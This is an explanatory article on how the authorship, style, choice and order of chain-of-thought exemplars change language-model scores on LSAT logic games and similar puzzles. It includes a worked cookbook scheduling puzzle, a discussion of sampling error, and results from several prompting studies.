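# How hand-written chain-of-thought exemplars and their authors affect language-model scores on logic puzzles

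## Logic games, worked exemplars and what their author decides

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. To test one on a logic puzzle, a researcher gives it a text that contains the puzzle (the prompt) and compares the answer in its continuation with the official one. Since 2022 many researchers have put a few solved puzzles, called exemplars, into the prompt before the puzzle the model must answer. Each exemplar includes a rationale, which is the written reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. The person who wrote the rationale is its author (some papers say "annotator"). Most puzzles have many correct rationales, so two careful authors seldom write the same prompt, and the same model can score differently on the same test questions depending on which author's prompt it is given.

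The examples in this section are mainly logic games from the American law-school entrance exam. Each question has exactly one right answer, but there are usually several sound ways to reach it.

### Logic games and the datasets built from them

A logic game is a puzzle from the analytical-reasoning section of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). A short scenario introduces a handful of people or things and some places to put them, and a few rules restrict who or what can go where. Five or six multiple-choice questions follow, each with five options. They ask what must be true, what could be true, or which complete arrangement follows all the rules. Some questions add a condition that applies only to that question. The text contains everything needed to solve the puzzle.

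Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis that tested several language models on these games, sorts them into three main types:

- In an in-and-out game, every item goes to one of two sides, and most of the rules have the form "if this, then that".
- In a sequence game, the items go into an order. One of Malik's samples stacks the six layers of a cake, with the marzipan layer directly above the lemon one.
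- In a grouping game, the items go into several groups, as when a manager splits six employees among three information booths.

Malik collected 413 questions, of which 184 belong to sequence games, 181 to grouping games and 48 to in-and-out games. Games that combine these types are common.

These labels are not standard. *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) divides the games into ordering, grouping and assignment. Its sample grouping game divides seven directors between two committees, which fits Malik's description of an in-and-out game, and its sample assignment game gives five cashiers one weekday each, which could also be classed as a sequence. The cookbook game below is in-and-out under Malik's classification, but its accompanying explanation calls it a grouping scenario. Results for "grouping games" in two papers may therefore concern different puzzles.

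The LSAT no longer contains logic games. People usually draw diagrams to solve these games, and two blind people objected that they could not do so. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the test, reached a settlement with the two in 2019. In *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, Krinsky announced for the council that, as a result, the games would end after the June 2024 test and a second section of Logical Reasoning (questions about short arguments) would replace them from August. The April 2025 test, which Ku (2026) used in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, has 50 Logical Reasoning questions, 27 reading comprehension questions and no games.

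The old games are still used as a benchmark, but no new ones are being administered. Ku could pick an exam released after the tested models' training data ended, which is no longer possible with new logic games. Many of the old games have been online for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Malik tested for this by moving the correct option through all five positions, assuming that a model that had memorized a question would do better with the options in their original places. GPT-4 scored 32.2% with the correct option in its original place and 33.0% over all placements, so the test found no sign of memorization. This is mildly reassuring about models from early 2024, but it isn't evidence about later ones.

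Most papers draw their games from AR-LSAT, the dataset that Zhong and colleagues built from nearly 90 exams given between 1991 and 2016. Its 2,046 questions are split into 1,585 for training, 231 for development and 230 for testing. Most published scores come from the test questions. Ten undergraduates with no LSAT training averaged 59.7% on nearly 100 of the dataset's questions. The language models of the time, after training on the games, got between 21.4% and 23.1% of the test questions right.

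A few similar puzzles appear in the same literature:

- Coin-flip tracking states that a coin is heads up, lists people who do or do not flip it, and asks whether it is still heads up.
- CLUTRR consists of short stories about families and asks how two of the people are related when the story gives only the links between them.
- Deduction puzzles give a few clues about the order of some objects and ask which statement follows; zebra puzzles extend this to a grid, where the solver matches, say, houses, owners and pets.

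### Three ways to prompt

In standard prompting, the user asks for the answer alone, and any exemplars show only questions and answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with an exemplar about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, followed by only the answer, 11. The model then gets a question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6, and wrongly answers 27.

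Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting keeps the exemplars and adds a rationale to each. In the same illustration, the added rationale is that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given this prompt, the model writes out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers correctly. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such exemplars by hand for most of their arithmetic tests.

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting uses no exemplars. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. With an OpenAI model of 2022, the added sentence raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight hand-written exemplars raised it to 93.0%. On GSM8K, a harder set, accuracy was 10.4% with neither, 40.7% with the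 sentence and 48.7% with the exemplars. So at least on arithmetic, most of the gain came without an exemplar author, and the exemplars added a smaller amount.

Exemplars do not retrain the model. They are part of the text that it continues, and they change which continuations are likely. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, write this as

$$\Pr(\text{rationale and answer} \mid E, Q) = \Pr(\text{rationale} \mid E, Q) \times \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{rationale}, E, Q)$$

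where $E$ is the set of exemplars, $Q$ is the question, and the rationale and answer are the ones that the model writes. The first factor is where an author has the most obvious influence: the exemplars affect what reasoning the model writes, and the answer then depends on that reasoning. The second factor still contains $E$, so the exemplars can also affect the answer directly, for instance through the form in which it appears.

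The imitation shows in the models' wording. Yang and colleagues counted types of words in three open models' solutions to GSM8K problems. The models used more connecting words, such as "So", "Then" and "Therefore", and fewer verbs when the prompt contained exemplars than when it contained the zero-shot sentence. This happened even when the exemplars came from an unrelated task, such as judging sentences about sports. The models still did arithmetic in those cases, so they had copied the exemplars' style but not their subject.

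Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, finding that for recent models on mathematics problems, exemplars mostly set the format of the answer and do not improve the reasoning. Neither paper includes tests on logic games, and both cover different models from those in most logic-game studies.

How much copying can help depends on the puzzle. For coin flips, Wei and colleagues point out that the exemplars already contain the whole method (count the flips, check whether the number is odd), so the model only has to repeat the steps with new names. In logic games, the deductions that solve the cookbook game don't help with the cake game. The model can carry over only general habits, such as restating the rules or checking every option, and exemplar authors differ in these habits.

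### One game, two correct rationales

The following game comes from Malik's thesis, with the wording shortened. A publisher will bring out six cookbooks, K, L, M, N, O and P, each in either the fall or the spring, under four rules:

1. M and P come out in different seasons.
2. K and N come out in the same season.
3. If K comes out in the fall, so does O.
4. If M comes out in the fall, N comes out in the spring.

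In this question, M comes out in the fall, and the solver must choose which two books could also come out then. The options are K and O (A), L and N (B), L and O (C), N and P (D), and O and P (E).

With M in the fall, N must be in the spring by rule 4, K by rule 2, and P by rule 1. L and O can go in either season, so the answer is C. Without the rules, there would be 64 ways to distribute the six books. The rules allow 10, and only 4 of those have M in the fall.

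An author who likes to make deductions first might write this rationale:

> M is in the fall. By rule 4, N is in the spring. By rule 2, K is in the same season as N, so K is in the spring too. By rule 1, P is not with M, so P is in the spring. Rule 3 only matters when K is in the fall, so O can go in either season. No rule mentions L. The only books that can join M in the fall are L and O. Therefore the answer is C.

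An author who prefers to test the options might write this one:

> We test each pair with M in the fall. (A) K and O: If K is in the fall, so is N (rule 2), but then M must be in the spring (contrapositive of rule 4), so this pair is impossible. (B) L and N: N in the fall again puts M in the spring, so this pair is impossible. (C) L and O: L, M and O go in the fall, and K, N and P go in the spring. M and P are apart, K and N are together, K is not in the fall, and N is in the spring. All four rules hold, so this pair is possible. (D) N and P: N in the fall puts M in the spring, as in B, so this pair is impossible. (E) O and P: P cannot share a season with M (rule 1), so this pair is impossible. Therefore the answer is C.

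A logic teacher would give both full marks.

### What the author decided

The most visible difference is the order of the steps. The first author works forward from the condition and looks at the options only at the end. The second never states outright what follows from M being in the fall. Neither order is best for every question. For a question that asks which complete schedule is acceptable (15.6% of the AR-LSAT test set, by Zhong and colleagues' count), going through the options is natural because each can be checked directly against the rules. For a question with an added condition, a few deductions are often enough to find the answer. Malik saw this variety as a difficulty for exemplars in general and chose a fixed plan that combines both approaches: describe the setup, restate the rules, deduce what follows, then go through the options.

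An author also decides how much detail to include. The first rationale above has 85 words and the second about 130, while the one in Malik's thesis for the same question has about 420. Much of the extra length comes from solving the game as a whole before turning to the question. For example, it covers what happens if K and N come out in the fall, which cannot occur here because M is already there. This is useful for a student who has five more questions to answer about the same cookbooks, but it is much less clear that it helps a model that will next see a different game. An author also has to decide when to stop. The second rationale goes on to test D and E after showing that C is possible, although only one option can be right.

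The author also chooses the notation. Both rationales above use sentences, but rule 4 could be written as "M = fall → N = spring", or with 1 for fall and 0 for spring. Malik's rationale uses "KN" for the pair of books that must stay together, a shorthand that test-preparation courses teach.

A less obvious decision is whether to use contrapositives. The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A", and the two are logically equivalent. For rule 4, it is "if N comes out in the fall, M comes out in the spring". The second author uses it to reject options A and B. The first author doesn't need it, so a model given only the first rationale is shown no contrapositive. Malik's rationale states the contrapositives of both conditional rules.

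There is some reason to think that this matters, because models made related mistakes. Malik checked GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 20 in-and-out questions by hand. GPT-3.5 failed to apply a contrapositive in three answers and GPT-4 in two. More often they read a rule backwards, from "if A, then B" to "if B, then A", which GPT-3.5 did four times and GPT-4 three times. Each also inferred "if not A, then not B" twice. In the cookbook game, a solver who made that last mistake would reason that K is not in the fall and therefore O is not either, which would eliminate the correct option and leave none. Both rationales avoid this mistake, and the first explains why rule 3 does not apply. An author could easily omit that explanation, and the rationale would still be correct. The error counts show where help would be useful, but demonstrating the right inference may not stop a model from making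 the wrong one on another puzzle.

The author's last decision is how to word the closing sentence. Malik ended every rationale with the same phrase, followed by the letter of the answer, so that a program could find the model's choice. Malik also confirmed that the models copied the phrase. A rationale that closed with "so it has to be L and O" would be just as sound logically, but its format would cause trouble for the scoring program.

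An exemplar can have more than one author. Malik adapted the rationales from explanations by Khan Academy, a free teaching site, and by an LSAT preparation site, reformatting them and adding signposts. So people writing for human students made most of the decisions above, and Malik made the rest while writing for a model.

### Accuracy, chance and sampling error

Accuracy is the share of test questions for which the model's final answer matches the official one. It doesn't measure the quality of the model's rationale, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning counts as correct. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 20% with five options.

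A score on a limited number of questions is partly luck. Suppose that a model has probability $p$ of getting any one question right, and that the questions are independent. Each result is then 1 or 0 with variance $p(1-p)$, the average over $n$ questions has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and $p$, is the square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

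For a guesser on the AR-LSAT test set, $p = 0.20$ and $n = 230$, so the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, so a guesser will usually score between about 15% and 25%. The best of the early models that Zhong and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 23.1%, well inside that range. The standard error is largest at $p = 0.50$, where it is 3.3 points and the range is about plus or minus 6.5 points. Each question is worth 0.43 points.

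LSAT questions are not fully independent, because five or six share one scenario and one misread rule can cause several wrong answers. The 230 test questions probably come from about 40 games, so the true uncertainty is likely larger than the formula gives. The formula also covers only chance variation from the choice of questions. It leaves out the spread, meaning how far accuracy varies across reasonable prompts for the same model and the same questions, which has to be measured separately.

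A floor effect occurs when a model scores so close to chance that changing the prompt produces no visible spread in its scores. Malik's results for GPT-3.5 are a likely example: 21.3% with standard prompting, 23.2% with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and 23.1% with one exemplar. These figures don't establish that GPT-3.5 is robust to the choice of prompt, because a model that can hardly solve the games under any of the three prompts would also have similar scores.

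The ceiling effect is the same thing near 100%, though the ceiling on AR-LSAT is slightly lower. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Draft-and-Prune* that eight of the 230 test questions have wrong official answers and one does not belong to its scenario, so a flawless solver would score about 96%. In their tests with three exemplars, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.65% (220 of 230), which a better set of exemplars could hardly have raised. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.04% with the same method, so different exemplars could still have raised or lowered its score.

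The top scores on the current LSAT, which has no logic games, are also close to the maximum. Ku tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning of their own before they answer. The six strongest scored between 92% and 100% on the April 2025 exam with a minimal prompt. On a larger set of 1,037 older questions, also without logic games, three quite different instructions changed the accuracy of each of these six by less than one point. High scores probably do not explain all of this stability, because two much smaller reasoning models scored about 57% and 63% on the same questions and their scores moved by no more than 1.5 points. None of Ku's prompts contained exemplars, so the experiment tested the wording of instructions but not the effect of an author's rationales.

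## Experiments that changed the author of the exemplars

The most direct way to measure an author's influence is to have someone else write the rationales while keeping the model, the test questions and the exemplar puzzles fixed. Wei and colleagues did this in the 2022 paper that introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Their experiment is small but covers nine tasks, and its results support two rather different conclusions.

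### Three authors and one model

Three members of Wei and colleagues' team of nine, called Annotators A, B and C, independently wrote rationales for the same exemplars. The paper's main results use A's rationales. The annotators' only instruction was to write the step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer, so each wrote in a personal style. But they knew the goal of the method, which an outside author might not have known.

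Wei and colleagues used LaMDA 137B, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because further queries to GPT-3 and PaLM, their other large models, were limited and expensive. They ran SayCan, a set of only 120 examples, on PaLM instead.

In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of two words, so "Elon Musk" becomes "nk". In sports understanding, it judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In date understanding, it infers a date from a few hints, and in SayCan, it lists robot actions that would fulfil a request. The last four rows are sets of arithmetic word problems. All figures are accuracies in percent.

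| Task | Standard prompting | Author A | Author B | Author C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 49.0 ± 2.1 | 99.6 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 7.9 | 71.4 ± 11.1 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 5.8 ± 0.6 | 77.5 ± 3.8 | 76.0 ± 1.9 | 68.1 ± 2.2 |
| Sports understanding | 59.5 ± 3.0 | 85.8 ± 1.8 | 75.4 ± 2.7 | 81.1 ± 3.6 |
| Date understanding | 21.5 ± 0.6 | 26.8 ± 2.1 | 27.4 ± 1.7 | 25.5 ± 2.5 |
| SayCan (PaLM) | 80.8 ± 1.8 | 91.7 ± 1.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 | 85.0 ± 1.8 |
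| GSM8K | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 14.3 ± 0.4 | 15.5 ± 0.6 | 17.6 ± 1.0 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.4 | 35.2 ± 0.4 | 37.5 ± 2.0 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.7 | 46.5 ± 0.4 | 48.7 ± 0.7 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 57.9 ± 1.5 | 58.2 ± 1.0 | 60.1 ± 2.0 |

Each plus-or-minus figure is a standard deviation over five runs, each with the same exemplars in a different random order. It measures variation due to exemplar order, not variation due to the choice of test questions or differences between authors. With C's rationales, the coin-flip score averaged 71.4%, but a single order typically gave a result about 11 points above or below that. B's and C's averages are 6 points apart, less than either standard deviation, so there is little reason to rank B above C on this task. A's lead over both is much too large for exemplar order to explain.

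The order of the exemplars mattered a lot for B and C but hardly at all for A, which is odd because all three used the same questions. Wei and colleagues suspect that several exemplars in a row with the same answer bias the model towards that answer. If so, something in A's rationales prevented that bias, though A's score of 99.6% also left little room for variation. The paper's appendix includes only A's coin-flip rationales, so readers can't compare them with the others. A counts the flips, but another author could just as correctly track whether the coin is heads or tails after each person.

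The appendix has all three versions of the arithmetic exemplars, and the differences between them look minor. In one exemplar, a server room has nine computers, and five more arrive each day from Monday to Thursday. C counts the days, states the daily number, multiplies and then adds. A does much the same in slightly fewer words. B doesn't count the days and opens with "5 computers were installed from monday to thursday", which is false because five is the number per day. The multiplication that follows is right. In another exemplar, a boy gets two toys from each parent. A and B add all four at once, while C adds the mother's two and then the father's two.

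C's prompt had the highest average on all four arithmetic sets. The smaller steps may have helped, but C's rationales differ from the others in several ways, and this experiment can't separate their effects. The score differences are also modest. On GSM8K, C leads A by 3.3 points. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of a score near 15% is about 1 point, and the lead is probably more than luck, though not by a wide margin.

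### Two readings of the table

In all 27 comparisons, the prompt with rationales beat standard prompting, whoever wrote it. Wei and colleagues inferred that the method's success doesn't depend on a particular linguistic style, and they described the arithmetic gains as robust to different annotators.

This seems right for the question being tested, which was whether written reasoning helps at all. A skeptic could have suspected that it helped only because A was good at writing it. But the claim that every author won "by a large margin" is a little too strong. C's SayCan prompt gained 4.2 points, which is about five questions out of 120, and C's gain on date understanding was 4.0 points with a deviation of 2.5.

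The same table shows that the size of the gain depended on the author. On coin flips, A's rationales added 50.6 points to standard prompting and C's added 22.4. On sports understanding, A's added 26.3 and B's added 15.9. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, citing the coin-flip scores as evidence that prompt engineering still matters.

Raw accuracy actually understates the coin-flip difference, because a model that only guesses gets half of those questions right. Suppose that a model solves a share $s$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, and that the chance level is $c$. Its accuracy $a$ is then

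$$a = s + (1-s)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

With $c = 0.5$, A's prompt corresponds to $s = 0.99$, B's to 0.55 and C's to 0.43. This is a crude model, since real errors can be systematic rather than random, but it implies that LaMDA solved almost all of the problems with A's eight short rationales and fewer than half with C's. If C had been the only author, readers would have concluded from the paper that LaMDA tracks coins unreliably.

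The two readings don't really conflict. The experiment is good evidence that rationales beat bare answers, but it gives reason for caution about the size of the improvement. A published accuracy doesn't measure the model's ability alone, because it also depends on who wrote the exemplars.

The table also doesn't show that any author was generally better. Author C was ahead on every arithmetic set but behind on coin flips, last letters, dates and SayCan. Author A led on four of the five non-arithmetic tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that someone who writes good exemplars for arithmetic will also write good ones for logic games.

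### The list that only one author could reverse

The paper's most extreme author effect comes from preliminary experiments, described in two sentences, in which Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, despite their best attempts. A third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

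The paper gives no scores for the failed prompts and doesn't explain how the successful one differed. The prompts may have used different methods to reverse the list. One author might read the list from the end: the last item is E, the one before it is D. Another might build the answer by moving one item at a time to the front: A, then B A, then C B A. Both methods are correct, but the first makes a model that writes from left to right find its place in the original list at each step, while the second lets it copy what it has just written and add one item.

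In the main comparison, A, B and C wrote down their reasoning as it came to them, whereas the people working on list reversal were trying to make the prompt succeed, presumably over several attempts. Their results therefore reflect persistence and luck as well as personal style. This anecdote is too thinly documented to support any estimate, but it matters for logic games because it shows that a model can fail with two competent authors' prompts and still be able to do the task.

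It also suggests a bias in the published record. Without the third person, list reversal would have looked like a task that chain-of-thought prompting couldn't solve, and the team might have left it out. Tasks on which nobody found a good prompt are less likely to appear in a paper about prompting, so the tasks that do appear may make the choice of author look safer than it is.

### Three prompts for logic games, all near chance

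Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SATLM*, compared exemplar authors on actual LSAT logic games. They were mainly testing a method in which the model only translates a puzzle into formal logic and a separate program solves it, and they needed chain-of-thought scores as a baseline. They drew eight exemplars at random from the games and wrote rationales for them. In one of their illustrations, five students each visit one of three cities, and the solver has to decide whether an option must be true. The rationale supposes that the option is false, finds an arrangement that still obeys every rule, and therefore rejects the option.

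In Ye and colleagues' study, three team members each wrote a chain-of-thought prompt for the games. Accuracy was around 20% with all three prompts, which is chance level. The researchers don't give the three scores separately, but they note that other groups had reported similar results.

In their main table, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 22.0% with standard prompting and 23.5% with chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of three or four answers on 230 questions. Taking the most common answer from five attempts gave 23.1%. Two other OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, scored 23.9% and 21.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. All five scores are within the range expected from random guessing.

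Because of the floor effect, comparing this result with the coin-flip result doesn't show that logic games are less sensitive to the author. With $c = 0.2$, the formula above gives an accuracy of 21.6% for an author whose rationales let the model solve 2% of the questions, and 26.4% for one whose rationales let it solve 8%. Two scores in this region need to differ by about 7 or 8 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, if the guesses under the two prompts are roughly independent. Even a 9-point difference in the share of questions that the model can solve could therefore go unnoticed.

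If the three prompts had differed as much as A's and C's coin-flip prompts did, with solved shares of 99% and 43%, their accuracies would have been about 99% and 54%. The actual differences were much smaller, and none of the three authors wrote exemplars that made this model good at the games.

Three failures may be weak evidence, especially given the list-reversal case. If half of all competent authors could write a working prompt, three independent ones would still all fail one time in eight. The failures that other groups reported make chance a less plausible explanation. The simplest explanation is that models of that period couldn't solve most logic games by writing out their reasoning in a few hundred words, whatever their exemplars looked like. But that explanation concerns those models' ability, so an evaluator can't use it to predict how changing the author would affect a model that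 solves half of the games.

Comparing exemplar authors on logic games is useful only if the model's score can both rise and fall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83% when Ni and colleagues tested it with their own method, so it would have at least some room to move either way. The 2023 models' scores had no room to fall and, it seems, could not rise much.

### What an author effect can mean

In the simplest sense, an author effect is the change in accuracy when one person's rationales replace another's and everything else stays the same. Wei and colleagues measured this change. Its cause is hard to identify because a new author makes every decision again, from the order of the steps to the closing sentence, and may also make mistakes.

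Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, cite the 28.2-point gap between A and C as evidence of what they call style sensitivity. The gap is real, but the term assumes that style caused it. Without seeing C's coin-flip rationales, nobody can tell whether C wrote in a different tone, skipped the count, or used another method. Only a difference in tone would be a difference of style in the ordinary sense.

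Shum and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating style. They took eight exemplars that their program had selected for GSM8K and rewrote them by hand in what they considered a worse style, keeping the order and complexity the same. The originals did about 2% better. This is fairer to compare with the author gap on GSM8K, which was 3.3 points, than with the gap of 28.2 points. Style could therefore account for a good part of the small author effect on arithmetic. The test can't be carried over to coin flips, and it depends on the rewriters' idea of bad style. They describe good style as formal and detailed, with explicit connecting words and few abbreviations, but concede that they have no rigorous definition.

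*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) edited A's arithmetic rationales before using them in its own experiments. It put the facts from the question at the start, expanded steps that were too terse, and cut steps that didn't help. This in effect gave the rationales a second author, but the underlying reasoning stayed the same. The edits changed performance only slightly, which is consistent with the earlier evidence.

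Correctness probably matters more than style, at least when the errors are serious. Yang and colleagues found that misleading exemplars made models' behavior unstable. Careful authors rarely write misleading rationales for a problem about toys, but the risk is greater for logic games, where a rationale may run to several hundred words and a reversed conditional is easy to overlook. An apparent difference in style between two authors' LSAT exemplars could be a mistake by one of them.

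B and C each wrote only one set of rationales per task, and a second set by B would have scored differently. A did write a second set for some of the tasks, in a deliberately concise style, and on GSM8K that moved the score by about as much as replacing A with C did. Some of the apparent difference between authors may therefore be ordinary variation between drafts. Separating the effect of the author from the effect of the particular text would require several independent sets from each author.

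Finally, three authors is a small sample, and small samples tend to miss the extremes. If authors' scores followed a normal distribution, ten authors would on average cover a range 1.8 times as wide as three. These three also worked in the same field and on the same paper, and knew what kind of text the method called for. A group that included an LSAT tutor, a logician and a student might well show a wider spread, or a narrower one if they all followed the same textbook. Neither Wei and colleagues' experiment nor the three prompts in *SATLM* shows which is more likely, because in both cases the authors were researchers testing their own methods.

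### Rationales by crowd workers

Wei and colleagues also tested exemplars written by crowd workers from outside the field. They drew three random sets of eight problems from GSM8K's training set, along with the crowd workers' solutions. On GSM8K's test problems, the model scored 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6% with the three sets, well above the 6.5% of standard prompting but below its scores with A, B and C. The researchers seem to have written better rationales than the crowd workers.

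But the problems changed along with the authors. To fit the exemplars into the model's limited input, Wei and colleagues had drawn only short problems with at most two steps. A comparison in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023) avoids most of this difficulty. A program first selected GSM8K problems on which the model was uncertain. One of the researchers then wrote rationales for them without trial and error. As an alternative, the researchers used the solutions already in GSM8K.

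Code-davinci-002 scored 82.2% on GSM8K with the researcher's rationales and 84.0% with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers' rationales also did better on two other arithmetic sets, by 1.2 points on ASDiv and 0.2 on SingleEq. This surprised the researchers. Differences this small could be due to chance, and taking a majority vote over 40 answers to each question may have reduced the author's influence. Still, these results show no sign that the researcher's expertise in prompting helped. The crowd workers' lower scores in 2022 seem more likely to have come from the easy problems in their exemplars, though the two experiments also used different models.

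### Rationales by models

In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran a more tightly controlled test than the original one, using rationales written by a language model, which can produce far more of them than a person can. All six had also worked on the 2022 paper. They started from a prompt of four to six exemplars with human-written rationales. For each exemplar in turn, they had the model write 1,024 new rationales, guided by the other exemplars, and kept those that ended in the right answer. They then replaced the human-written rationale with one of these, chosen at random, and measured accuracy again, leaving the questions and all the other rationales unchanged.

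PaLM 540B was tested on four short language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy varied substantially with the rationale used, and was often higher with a rationale the model had generated than with the human one. For the review snippet "contains no wit, only labored gags", the human rationale was that the first half is clearly negative, and one of the model's was that both halves are. The two rationales seem similar in quality.

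On three of these four tasks, prompts with human-written rationales scored significantly lower than the same exemplars without rationales. This limits Wei and colleagues' reassuring conclusion. Every author's exemplars beat standard prompting on tasks that mostly take several steps of reasoning, but human-written rationales can lower scores on tasks that people solve at a glance. Logic games clearly take several steps, so this risk is probably smaller for them.

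*Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2023) contains the best comparison of human and model authors on puzzles. Its program first has ChatGPT solve 20 training puzzles without exemplars. It then repeatedly picks one puzzle, shows the model five of the others with their current solutions, and asks for a new solution. The new solution replaces the old one if its answer is right; otherwise, the program almost always discards it. After as many as 20,000 rounds, the five solutions that work best as exemplars on the training puzzles go into the final prompt.

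They compared the result with the human-written prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, and with a simpler procedure, Auto-CoT. In their version of Auto-CoT, the model also writes its own solutions and the program picks the ones that work best on the training puzzles, but without rounds of rewriting. The accuracies are for ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), in percent.

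| Task | Human-written | Auto-CoT | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 63.1 | 53.2 | 66.3 |
| Temporal sequences | 66.8 | 80.8 | 93.2 |
| Penguins in a table | 67.1 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 58.0 | 52.4 | 72.8 |
| Object counting | 95.6 | 88.8 | 97.2 |

Logical deduction, a set of ordering puzzles, is the closest of these tasks to an LSAT sequence game. The human author's prompt scored 10 points higher than Auto-CoT on it and 3 points lower than Reprompting. In temporal sequences, the solver works out when a person was free to visit a place, given what they did during the rest of the day. The human author's prompt scored 14 points lower than Auto-CoT on this task and 26 points lower than Reprompting.

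The table shows that a human-written prompt can leave much of a model's ability unused, even on puzzles where it comfortably beats standard prompting. It doesn't show that models write better rationales than people, because the exemplar puzzles changed along with the author. The program also tried thousands of candidates and kept the ones that raised the score, while the human prompts had not gone through any comparable selection on these puzzles with this model. A fair comparison would let a person write many drafts and keep the best.

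Much of the benefit of model-written exemplars seems to come from how they are selected. When Shum and colleagues drew exemplars at random from a pool of model-written ones, accuracy varied widely and was often lower than with the human-written prompts, although the random draws did better on average on a few tasks. Exemplars selected by their program beat the human-written prompts on all 11 tasks. On last-letter concatenation with four words, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 75.0% with code-davinci-002.

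One result from Xu and colleagues isolates the effect of changing the author more cleanly, although both authors were models. In one run of their search, the older text-davinci-003 wrote the first set of solutions, and in another, ChatGPT wrote them. In both runs, text-davinci-003 did all of the rewriting and answered the test questions. Its accuracy on temporal sequences was 28.4% with its own first drafts and 99.2% with ChatGPT's. Xu and colleagues explain that text-davinci-003 could follow and recombine good solutions but was poor at coming up with varied ones. This resembles the list-reversal result, in that the model already had the ability, but whether it showed depended on who had written the examples.

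All of these procedures check a rationale only by its final answer. Shum and colleagues justify this by assuming that a correct answer requires correct reasoning. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where lucky guesses are rare, but Wei and colleagues had already warned that a model can easily reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question through wrong reasoning. Logic games have five options, so if a model is guessing, one in five of its bad rationales will pass on average. A person, or a program that can check the rules, would still need to read the reasoning in model-written LSAT exemplars.

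Xu and colleagues also found that rationales that work well for one model may work badly for another, even when the second model can do nearly as well with its own prompt. An author effect measured on LaMDA therefore can't be assumed to hold for other authors or models. The effect may well be smaller for recent models, since exemplars helped them little on mathematics in tests by Cheng and colleagues.

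## Choosing which puzzles to demonstrate, how many and in what order

The experiments on exemplar authors mostly kept the puzzles fixed, but the choice of puzzles, their number and their order can also change a score. Malik varied all three on LSAT logic games. The experiment is small and the model was weak at the games, but the thesis lists the score of every prompt, so readers can check individual results as well as averages.

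### Thirty-two prompts from a pool of five

Malik used in-and-out games because GPT-4 had done well on them without exemplars. The dataset has 48 such questions, counting those from hybrid games. Malik picked five by hand as exemplars, with rationales adapted from the test-preparation sites, and used the other 43 as the test. The five exemplars cover several hybrid types, and one is the cookbook game. None is very easy, because in early trials easy exemplars had led the model to write terse, incorrect reasoning. The thesis gives no figures for those trials.

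GPT-3.5 then answered the 43 questions with prompts of one to five exemplars. It answered each question five times, with the options rotated so that the correct one appeared once under each letter. Each score is therefore based on 215 answers but only 43 different questions. The rotation keeps a preference for one letter from distorting the average, so a model that always answered E would score exactly 20%.

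| Exemplars | Runs | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot chain-of-thought) | 1 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 26.4 | 24.7 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 23.7 | 20.5 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 22.0 | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 21.1 | 13.5 | 28.4 |

Two entries differ from the thesis's summary table. That table gives an average of 20.0% for four exemplars, but the five scores in the appendix average 22.0%. It also lists nine runs with three exemplars, which would bring the total number of runs with exemplars to 33. The text and appendix both give a total of 32, and the appendix lists only eight runs with three exemplars. Those eight runs use three sets of puzzles in rotated orders, with one rotation of one set missing, so nine runs were probably planned but only eight documented.

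Malik concludes that exemplars matched to the type of game can improve GPT-3.5's accuracy, since four prompts scored above 28%. But the average of all 32 runs is 23.4%, practically the same as without exemplars, so picking a prompt at random would not have helped on average. Picking the best prompt after seeing the scores overstates the method's benefit.

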